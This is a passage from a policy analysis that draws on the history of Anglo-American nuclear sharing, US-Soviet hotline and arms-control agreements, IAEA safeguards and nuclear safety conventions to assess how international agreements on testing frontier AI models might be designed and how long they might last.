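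Some of the predictions conflict. Downs and colleagues' argument favours a small group of committed countries, while Gilligan's favours inviting many from the start. The better choice probably depends on the task. A small group makes sense for mutual recognition, because one lax member could weaken it for everyone. Incident reporting could include many countries from the start, because their duties can differ. Kenya could promise less than the United States without reducing what anyone else had to report.

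The theories also leave it unclear whether the United States would still want a wider agreement once it had the bilateral deals it needed. In Verdier's nuclear case, the founders wanted a common text because it was the easiest way to bring in a large number of states. If only a handful of states matter for frontier AI, the United States may be content with a few separate deals, which would then substitute for a wider agreement even if nobody intended that. If dangerous abilities spread to models that anyone can download, the United States would need cooperation from many more governments and would have more reason to want a common text.

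### Politics outside the models

These models mostly treat each government as a single decision-maker and barely include companies. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice*, De Bièvre and van Ommeren (2021) trace governments' choices in trade to the interests of firms, and argue that firms with distinctive products tend to prefer bilateral deals. AI developers have even more influence over cooperation on testing than firms have over trade policy. A theory that explains what the US and UK governments want may therefore fail to predict what their institutes can test.

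Verdier's model also treats the nuclear powers as one player. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests that the non-proliferation treaty's success may have depended on a period when two superpowers dominated and were willing to cooperate on it. The United States and China have not yet shown that they would cooperate in this way on AI. If they competed for members by offering easier terms, each state could demand more in return for joining, and the model cannot represent that competition.

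The theories explain the form of an agreement better than its timing. Researchers usually estimate the costs after they know the outcome, which can make a mixture of agreements look inevitable. The theories would not have predicted when the 2026 dispute over Britain's access to American models would begin or end.

The largest gap in these theories concerns whether agreements last. Thompson and Verdier assume that states carry out the offers they accept and that promises are credible on both sides. Both Verdier and Downs and colleagues allow for cheating, but they assume that the gains and penalties states weigh stay the same over time. A new AI model can change what a government would gain by cheating within months of signing, so a sanction or payment that was enough at first could become too small.

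## Nuclear agreements between two governments

Some nuclear agreements are old enough to show what happens when the original terms no longer suit one side. The United States cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, a year after they had built the bomb together, then resumed it under a 1958 agreement that is still in force. It also made many agreements with the Soviet Union. Most of those about communication have survived, but the three best-known treaties limiting weapons have all ended.

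### The wartime promises to Britain

In 1941 British scientists understood better than the Americans how to build an atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Winston Churchill that British research was "a dwindling asset".

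Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec in August 1943 that began with a promise never to use the bomb against each other (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). They also agreed not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, and Churchill let the president decide what Britain would get from any postwar industrial benefits. Scientists doing the same research were to share everything, but the exchange of knowledge about designing and operating large plants depended on ad hoc arrangements, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history by Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser. Britain would need that knowledge most once it began its own programme.

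In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill went further and agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. This written commitment was far stronger than anything in the 2024 memorandum on AI, but according to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it. In July 1945, three months after Roosevelt's death, Churchill sent the American secretary of war a photograph of the document. It survives as the US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944).

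### Why the sharing stopped in 1946

Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new memorandum in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant plant designs. Each signatory could interpret the phrase in his own way, and the American interpretation prevailed because the United States held the information.

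Arneson records two other American objections. Officials worried about the security of reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought the United Nations Charter would require them to register, and so publish, a revised agreement, which could upset UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Those talks failed anyway, but hopes for a multilateral agreement had delayed a bilateral one, which is unusual.

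Senator Brien McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made the break much harder to repair. It prohibited most sharing, with penalties up to death. McMahon later said publicly that nobody had shown the wartime agreements to the Senate committee that framed the law. Churchill told the House of Commons that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement in 1952, and that the senator replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954).

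That remark is the best evidence that secrecy ruined the partnership, but it is weaker than it looks. Churchill made it in a speech blaming Attlee for the loss of British rights, and he was reporting a private conversation with a man who had since died. The talks with Truman's officials had also broken down months before the Act passed, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the Americans who wanted to share nothing. If Congress had known about the agreements, it might have written an exception for Britain, but Truman's officials would probably still have refused to hand over plant designs.

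The agreement's lack of legal standing mattered too. Neither Parliament nor Congress had approved it, and Churchill did not dispute Attlee's recollection that the War Cabinet never learned the details. A private promise by a president could not stop Congress from passing a law that contradicted it. The agreement also depended heavily on Roosevelt and Churchill personally, so it was vulnerable once Roosevelt died and Churchill lost the 1945 election.

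Even so, a well-known and properly ratified Quebec Agreement might have run into trouble. Arneson points out that its sole purpose was to build a bomb as quickly as possible during the war. By September 1945 the Americans had the bomb and no longer needed British scientists.

### The partial arrangement of 1948

Britain and the United States had been splitting new uranium ore equally, which left about 3,200 tons in Britain while the American bomb programme was running short. On 7 January 1948 they and Canada agreed on a *modus vivendi*, a temporary working arrangement. The United States got all of the Belgian Congo's production for two years and most of Britain's idle stock. It also got rid of the clause requiring British consent before it used the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas.

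In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Robert Lovett (1948) told a congressional committee that the exchange of information heavily favoured America: "We stand to learn more than we give." He explained that the arrangement was written as a committee minute so that it would not need the Senate's approval. This time, members of Congress knew about the arrangement.

The arrangement still achieved little for Britain, which had given up its main bargaining chip in exchange for information that the Americans could keep restricting. The Americans shared less than the British wanted, and once they had their uranium they had little reason to share more. Then in early 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on both countries' programmes, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A policy paper in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National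 Security Affairs* told officials to assume that the rate at which allies leaked atomic information to Moscow "would be very high". Openness with Congress was therefore not enough to make an arrangement work.

### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a thermonuclear weapon in 1957, so withholding the basic secrets no longer achieved much. Congress had already loosened the law in 1954, and the two governments made a modest agreement on sharing information in 1955. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed Washington. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, wrote to Dwight Eisenhower to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts, and in 1958 Congress amended the law again to allow much closer cooperation with Britain.

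The resulting treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), provides for exchanges of classified information on weapons design and for the sale of a submarine reactor. Its promises are loose. Each government shares only what it judges will help its own security without unreasonable risk, and everything is subject to national law. The AI memorandum of 2024 has a similar loophole, but in 1958 American law had just been rewritten to permit the sharing.

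The governments have revised the agreement repeatedly, starting in 1959, when they allowed Britain to buy weapon components. The Acronym Institute (2004) lists seven sets of amendments published between then and 1995, and others followed in 2004, 2014 and 2024. American law required the 1959 text to be submitted to Congress for sixty days before it could take effect. These revisions gave officials regular chances to fix problems and made each new administration review the agreement.

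The 2024 amendment removed the expiry date on transfers of nuclear material and equipment, which the governments had been renewing about every ten years. Under the consolidated text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), either government can end the exchange of information on one year's notice, although news reports often call the agreement indefinite. The 1958 terms allowed this only at the end of the first ten years and every five years after that, so this part of the agreement is now easier to leave. The amendment also bars the governments from taking disputes to an outside body and keeps shared secrets protected after termination.

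The agreement no longer has an expiry date, so the British government does not have to bring it back to Parliament every decade. *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024) records that a defence official described some of the changes to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee as "housekeeping", then withdrew the word after a peer objected that a routine chance for scrutiny was disappearing. Supporters thought an indefinite agreement suited such an important alliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Lords urge AUKUS expansion to Canada, Japan, South Korea*. The change protects the transfers from a missed deadline, but it also means that the government no longer has to explain periodically why the arrangement is still worthwhile.

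Both sides have something to gain. The official told the committee that Britain had saved a lot of money, though he could not say how much, and conceded that Britain received more material than it sent. He thought the Americans valued the expertise of British weapons scientists, who could bring a fresh perspective to shared problems. British officials have an interest in saying so, but Congress has kept accepting the arrangement.

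An early crisis exposed a limit of the Mutual Defence Agreement. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile on which Britain had planned to rely, and the agreement gave Britain no right to a replacement. John F. Kennedy and Macmillan met in the Bahamas that December and agreed on the sale of Polaris missiles, and a separate treaty then put the sale into effect. The two governments solved the problem through their wider relationship, as they may have done again in 2026.

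It is hard to tell how much the agreement's design contributed to its long life. Statute and routine exchange probably helped, because they created defenders of the partnership in both bureaucracies and made it less dependent on particular leaders. But the two countries also had a common enemy and belonged to NATO for the whole period. The treaty makes cooperation conditional on both taking part in a mutual defence arrangement, so good drafting would not have saved it if NATO had collapsed in 1970.

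### Comparison with the 2026 dispute over AI models

| | Nuclear sharing | Testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's claim | Secret promises by two leaders | Public memorandum that did not promise access; voluntary arrangements with companies |
| Loss of access | Officials refused plant designs, then Congress banned most sharing | Export directive in June; reported White House request in September |
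| British response | Telegrams to Truman, then its own bomb | Lobbying of the White House |
| Return of access | Partial in 1948, much fuller from 1958 | 18 days after the June shutdown; reportedly by mid-October after the September request |
| What Britain could offer | Scientists, uranium, later its own weapons research | Skill in testing models |

In both cases, being an ally did not entitle Britain to an exception. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Britain asked for an exemption during the June shutdown and did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies.

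The most important difference is that only Congress could reopen full cooperation after 1946, whereas in 2026 the White House could lift its own restrictions within weeks and reimpose them just as fast. Eisenhower thought the 1946 law was unreasonable to allies, but his view brought Britain few practical benefits for years. A statute makes whatever policy it contains harder to reverse, so American law excluded Britain from full cooperation before 1958 and helped preserve its access afterwards. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an American law authorising allied institutes to test models before release.

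Governments controlled the bomb, but private companies own the AI models, so a law that merely permitted sharing would leave Britain dependent on the companies' consent. Delay also matters more in AI, because a weapon design stays useful for decades, while testing a model is most valuable before its release, and a few weeks' delay can use up that whole period. The 2026 dispute was short by nuclear standards but could still have deprived Britain of much of what it wanted.

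Britain's position is weaker in AI in one respect. The official who gave evidence in 2024 said that the nuclear relationship was premised on Britain being an independent nuclear power, but Britain has no frontier AI model of its own. Although its testing expertise gives Washington a reason to cooperate, the United States could build the same expertise at home for far less than Britain would have to spend to catch up with American developers.

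### Hotlines, incidents at sea and missile launches

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link between their capitals. The hotline was a teletype rather than a telephone, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, and not to join the fighting.

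In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and provocations at sea. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their intentions. Naval officers were to meet every year to review complaints, which let them handle most incidents without involving politicians. A 1987 agreement set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock to pass on notifications. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

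The table sets the main agreements beside the three treaties that limited weapons.

| Agreement | Signed | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | 20 June 1963 | Direct link between the capitals | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Rules and signals for ships and aircraft | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Strict limits on missile defences | Ended 13 June 2002, after US withdrawal |
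| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended 2 August 2019, after US withdrawal |
| Launch notification agreement | 31 May 1988 | Notice of long-range missile launches | In force |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | Limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | Russia suspended participation in February 2023; expired 5 February 2026 |

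Each limit became less attractive to at least one party. The ABM Treaty prevented George W. Bush from building the defences he wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that violated the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. American officials also disliked being bound by a ban that did not apply to China. New START allowed only one extension, which the governments used in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty a year after invading Ukraine.

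### Why communication outlived limits

The most likely reason that agreements to communicate outlast limits on weapons is that they demand little of governments, which would gain little by breaking them. If Russia announces a missile test, it gives up almost nothing and avoids the risk that American officers mistake the launch for an attack. A limit on weapons requires a government to go without something its generals may want, and the sacrifice grows if a third country arms itself or the technology improves. Limits also need inspections, which cause further disputes.

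Exit clauses do not explain why the Incidents at Sea Agreement has outlasted the ABM and INF treaties, since all three let either side leave on six months' notice. Neither side has left the Incidents at Sea Agreement, even after serious breaches. Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and in 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic. Both navies still preferred to have rules they could cite when they complained about such incidents.

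One limit on weapons has also lasted, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974 and which prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. It fits the explanation, because both countries had stopped explosive testing by 1992, and since then the limit has not restricted anything they do. Whether an agreement lasts seems to depend more on what its parties must give up than on whether it concerns messages or weapons.

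In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notifications required by New START, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Notifications that help the other side check compliance with a treaty's limits are likely to end when the limits do, while warnings agreed on separately are more likely to last. The US-China incident line for AI is not attached to any limits, though it is tied to trade talks.

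An agreement can also remain in force without being used. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the special line between the two presidents, the more famous channel, was not in use. The next day Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine and warned the United States about half an hour beforehand through the risk reduction centres, a working-level channel.

Hotlines and crisis calls have worked less well between other rivals. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In 2023 China declined an American call about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering South Korea's hotline calls, most recently in April 2023. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained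 that India had not alerted it immediately, even though their militaries had a hotline.

These failures show that the explanation is incomplete. A channel that is easy to maintain is also easy to cut off, which makes silence a convenient way to protest. A government that has caused an accident may also need time to find out what happened, or prefer not to admit it. Ease of maintenance is probably not enough to keep a channel working. Both sides must also fear misunderstanding more than they value refusing to answer, as Washington and Moscow mostly have since 1962. China's government may sometimes weigh these differently, since uncertainty about its response can discourage American patrols near its coast.

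### How far the cases can be trusted

The list is not a fair sample, because historians and arms control specialists remember these agreements for their importance. It leaves out many minor agreements on both communication and limits. The three limiting treaties also have the same two parties, and the United States withdrew from two of them under presidents who were sceptical of arms control. American politics may therefore have ended those treaties, and limits may be no more fragile than hotlines.

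The difference in age is also smaller than it first appears. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and the ABM Treaty almost 30, while the launch notification agreement is 38 years old. The weapons limits may also have done more good while they lasted. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, but the number of wars the hotline prevented is unknown.

The best evidence on which agreements last comes from pairs that the same two governments made at almost the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the ABM Treaty on consecutive days in Moscow, and only the naval agreement survives. They signed the launch notification agreement the day before the INF Treaty entered into force, and only the notifications continue. In each pair the countries, the leaders and the later crises were the same, so those cannot explain why one agreement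 outlasted the other. Two pairs from the same two countries are a very small sample. They make it plausible that an AI incident line would outlast a limit on AI models, but we can't tell from them how likely that is or whether anyone would answer the line.

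## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear safety conventions

The United States and the Soviet Union also backed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 and has outlasted most of their weapons treaties. The United States had checked, through bilateral agreements, that countries buying its reactors and fuel did not use them to make bombs, and the IAEA gradually took over these checks. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes the change in detail. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and worked there for over twenty years, and the agency published his book, so he may be too kind to it, though he is frank about its failures.

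### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The American, British and Canadian leaders made the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards in November 1945, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007). An American committee then concluded that inspection would not be enough if national governments kept control of their nuclear industries. It wanted an international authority to own or run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch took this plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

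The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would move first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, before it would discuss how to stop anyone making more. Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme, so a better draft would probably not have saved the plan. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and inspections, much like the one most countries accepted twenty years later, but the Americans thought it too weak. The talks ended in 1949.

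Dwight Eisenhower proposed something smaller in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments with nuclear material would donate some of it to an agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped the donations would slowly shrink the stocks available for weapons, but the Soviet Union pledged only 50 kg of uranium-235 and Britain 20 kg, against 5,000 kg from the United States. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. The more modest part of his idea survived, which was that countries could get help with nuclear energy if they promised not to use it for weapons and accepted inspections.

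### How American inspections passed to the agency

Congress relaxed its nuclear secrecy law in 1954, and by the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Most of these agreements provided for American inspections, which the new agency was eventually to take over. The Soviet Union was competing for the same countries' friendship, and asked those it supplied only to promise peaceful use and to return the used fuel.

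When twelve governments drafted the agency's Statute in early 1956, the US delegation proposed procedures modelled on the inspection clauses in its bilateral agreements, and these became the article on safeguards. Very similar wording went into the treaty that set up Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute, so his account is much better evidence of copying than a resemblance between two AI memoranda.

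But for several years, the bilateral agreements left the agency with little to do. Many members of Congress preferred to choose the customers for American uranium themselves, and did not want it going through a body that included the Soviet Union. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom could check its own members' use of American supplies. The American governor on the agency's board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but Eisenhower cared more about strengthening Western Europe. The agency's inspectors stayed out of most of that region until the late 1970s.

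Japan helped to start the transfer. In 1958 it proposed putting its American-supplied programme under agency inspection, and the following year the agency approved its first safeguards, for a Japanese research reactor using Canadian uranium. The Soviet Union sided with India and other critics of inspection until June 1963, when it began to support inspection. Fischer thinks it was mainly concerned about West Germany's growing nuclear industry, which Moscow had no other way to monitor.

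That September the United States, Japan and the agency signed a trilateral agreement covering all American-supplied plants and fuel in Japan. Under this kind of agreement, the supplier kept its bilateral deal with the customer but suspended its own inspections while the agency carried them out. Washington then insisted on agency inspections whenever it made or amended an agreement with a country outside Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and worried that the agency might send nationals of a hostile state. They gave way because they still needed American supplies.

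Most other exporters soon followed, according to Grumm, a former head of the agency's safeguards department. By mid-1970 the agency had approved agreements covering 78 reactors in 32 states, up from 36 reactors in 11 states six years earlier. The bilateral agreements had been a first step, but the transfer to multilateral inspection began only when the main supplier was willing to put pressure on friendly states.

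### The non-proliferation treaty

Until 1970, safeguards mostly covered particular shipments and plants. A country could have one imported reactor under inspection and another reactor nearby that nobody inspected. *IAEA and International Safeguards* notes that the plants behind India's first nuclear test, in 1974, were not under the agency's safeguards, although other Indian plants were. Canada had supplied one of those plants, a reactor, after India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. India described the test as a peaceful explosion.

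The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, closed this gap for its members. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The agency could take on this work because its Statute let any state request inspection of its own activities. That provision had once looked useless because, as Fischer suggests in *Safeguards*, no sane state seemed likely to impose safeguards on itself.

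Between June 1970 and March 1971, a committee of 48 states settled the terms of a standard safeguards agreement. The Euratom countries without nuclear weapons, and Japan, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew their terms. Euratom wanted to do the inspecting itself, with the agency making only spot checks. In the end both bodies inspected, and Japan received similar treatment. The agency justified these arrangements on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction", because their real purpose was to bring West Germany and Japan into the treaty. The arrangements are an example of special terms for reluctant members within a common text.

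### Why suppliers kept their own conditions

The agency checks how a country uses nuclear material but does not decide what suppliers may sell. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can legally enrich uranium, which concentrates the isotope used in bombs, or reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium. Either ability brings it much closer to a weapon. A supplier can set stricter terms in a bilateral agreement. Since 1978, American law has required new agreements to make customers get American approval before they enrich, reprocess or transfer what they bought. The United States can also demand its material back if the customer explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement with the agency.

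Yugoslavia found that the agency could do little about these conditions. It had bought a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, though the agency was formally the supplier. When the American government said that the 1978 law required new terms, a delegation of Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors went to Vienna to ask the agency for help. The agency's director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success.

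Suppliers also coordinated their terms. Under rules they agreed in the 1970s, West Germany sold enrichment technology to Brazil on the condition that, for twenty years, Brazil would report any other plant it built using the same process and accept inspection of it. This condition depended heavily on Brazil's honesty, and it could not stop engineers from using their experience on a different process.

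After the 1991 Gulf War, the main nuclear suppliers began requiring safeguards on a buyer's whole nuclear programme as a condition of sale. This gave countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty a commercial reason to accept its inspections. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty, so their leverage depended on their willingness to keep enforcing the condition.

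### Safeguards step by step

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and giving the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. The state must also run its own accounting system, because the agency could not keep the accounts for every plant itself.

The accounts divide plants into "material balance areas", where operators can measure what enters and leaves. From time to time the operator measures the stock and compares it with the books:

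material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships 7,900 kg. By its records, 600 kg should remain, but the operator measures 580 kg. The missing 20 kg is only 0.25% of the year's throughput and may be a measurement error. In a 1967 trial at an American reprocessing plant, inspectors could not account for a little under 0.3% of the material. But the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the hypothetical plant could be missing enough for two bombs without the discrepancy looking obviously suspicious.

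Inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material by taking their own measurements, sealing containers and installing cameras. Routine inspections cover agreed points in declared plants, and a state can reject individual inspectors. The agency can request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needs the state's cooperation to carry it out.

If inspectors find a violation, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member governments. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement, which is partly a political judgment because governors answer to their governments. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

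The agency can withdraw its assistance or suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them, which Baruch had tried to prevent. Roberts (2012), in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that more money and better technology for inspections will not help unless governments confront the problem of how to respond when the agency detects a violation.

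### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared plants. These inspections checked that Iraq's accounts were correct but did not show whether they were complete. After the 1991 war, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for tiny particles that may reveal past nuclear work. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it remains voluntary.

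The accounts did expose a problem in North Korea. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the agency's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

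A bilateral agreement preserved part of the multilateral system in North Korea for eight years. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and help obtaining two reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium plants under the agency's supervision. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty allowed it to leave on three months' notice, and it kept the technology it had built as a member.

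The IAEA's Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, for failing to declare nuclear material and activities, and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December and widened them over the next few years, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits and inspections in a deal with six other governments, but the United States pulled out in 2018 and Iran later reduced the inspectors' access.

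On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts that the Board repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes make new sanctions unlikely, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

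By November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants. Their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They also had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the bombing, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. It no longer knows how much is left, and says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material.

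Iran's ambassador argues that the attacks destroyed the foundations for normal inspections, according to WSLS's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The objection has some practical merit, since a government at war will hesitate to say where its surviving uranium is. But the agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations on its own, and Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces for years before the bombing. If being attacked excused a country from its obligations, safeguards would lapse when other governments most needed them.

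### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals that had pursued sensitive nuclear work outside the non-proliferation treaty. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to create a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement. Both agencies inspect and reach their own conclusions, though they coordinate visits and share some equipment. Each neighbour has a strong reason to watch the other closely, while the IAEA reassures outsiders that the two are not colluding. Argentina joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

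The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is an unusually good example of a bilateral arrangement that was followed by a wider one and continued inside it. It is less clear that ABACC caused the later steps, because better relations and civilian governments could explain both ABACC and those steps.

The arrangement also protected some secrets. In 2004 Brazil did not want inspectors to see its enrichment centrifuges, and the two sides worked out a way to verify the material without a full view of the machines. AI developers would probably ask for something similar. But states can use a good bilateral arrangement as a reason to refuse further obligations. In 2011, when Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, the nuclear suppliers agreed to treat the four-party agreement as an alternative to it for sensitive exports.

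### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

Nuclear safety is a closer parallel than safeguards to much of the current work on AI, in which institutes look for dangerous flaws that developers have their own reasons to fix. Safeguards are meant for governments that may be cheating, while nuclear safety mostly concerns accidents that no government or operator wants and has no single material to count.

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after that. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The accident had given governments a reason to want treaties, and they could agree on them quickly partly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects after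 the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

Under the notification convention, a state must promptly warn other countries if an accident could send significant radiation across their borders. It can warn them directly or through the IAEA, which passes the information on, so a small country does not need its own hotline to every nuclear power. The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too. The assistance convention lets a state ask for help after an accident, but other governments decide what to offer.

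The duty to notify depends on a government admitting what happened. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air at levels too low to harm people there. Scientists concluded that the most likely source was in Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The convention stayed in force and the agency collected the measurements, but neighbouring governments never got the explanation they wanted.

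Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 to prevent accidents at nuclear power plants. Its members must have a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. They must also make each plant's licence holder primarily responsible for safety and require safety assessments throughout the plant's life. About every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets these duties. Other governments send written questions about the report and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna.

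This peer review has no inspectors and no penalties. A regulator may still prefer to fix a weakness before foreign colleagues ask about it, and can use their criticism when asking its own government for money. But the review relies on what governments choose to report, and diplomats may not want to embarrass one another. The IAEA also sends teams to look at plants, though only when a government invites them.

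After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment that would require new plants to prevent accidents that cause lasting contamination off site. The same aim would guide improvements to old plants. Governments could not agree on the amendment at a conference in February 2015, so they adopted the Vienna Declaration, which contained much the same principles but was not binding. The United States, which opposed the amendment, argued that ratification would take years and could leave countries under different rules. Critics suspected that the United States was more concerned about the cost of upgrading old reactors.

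Fischer observed in 1997 that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things went well and gave it a larger role when they went badly. The response to Fukushima suggests that this pattern has limits.

### The operators' own association

The companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It followed the example of an association that American operators had set up after Three Mile Island. Teams of engineers from other operators spend weeks at a plant, watch how people work and tell the management what is wrong. Their reports are confidential, so operators can be more candid than with journalists or foreign governments.

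Nuclear operators have a strong reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at one can lead governments to close others. Germany shut eight reactors after Fukushima, although none had had an accident. Most power companies also sell electricity in different markets, so they lose little by sharing advice. A disaster might harm all AI developers too, but they compete directly for customers and researchers, so a similar association would have to protect far more commercially valuable information.

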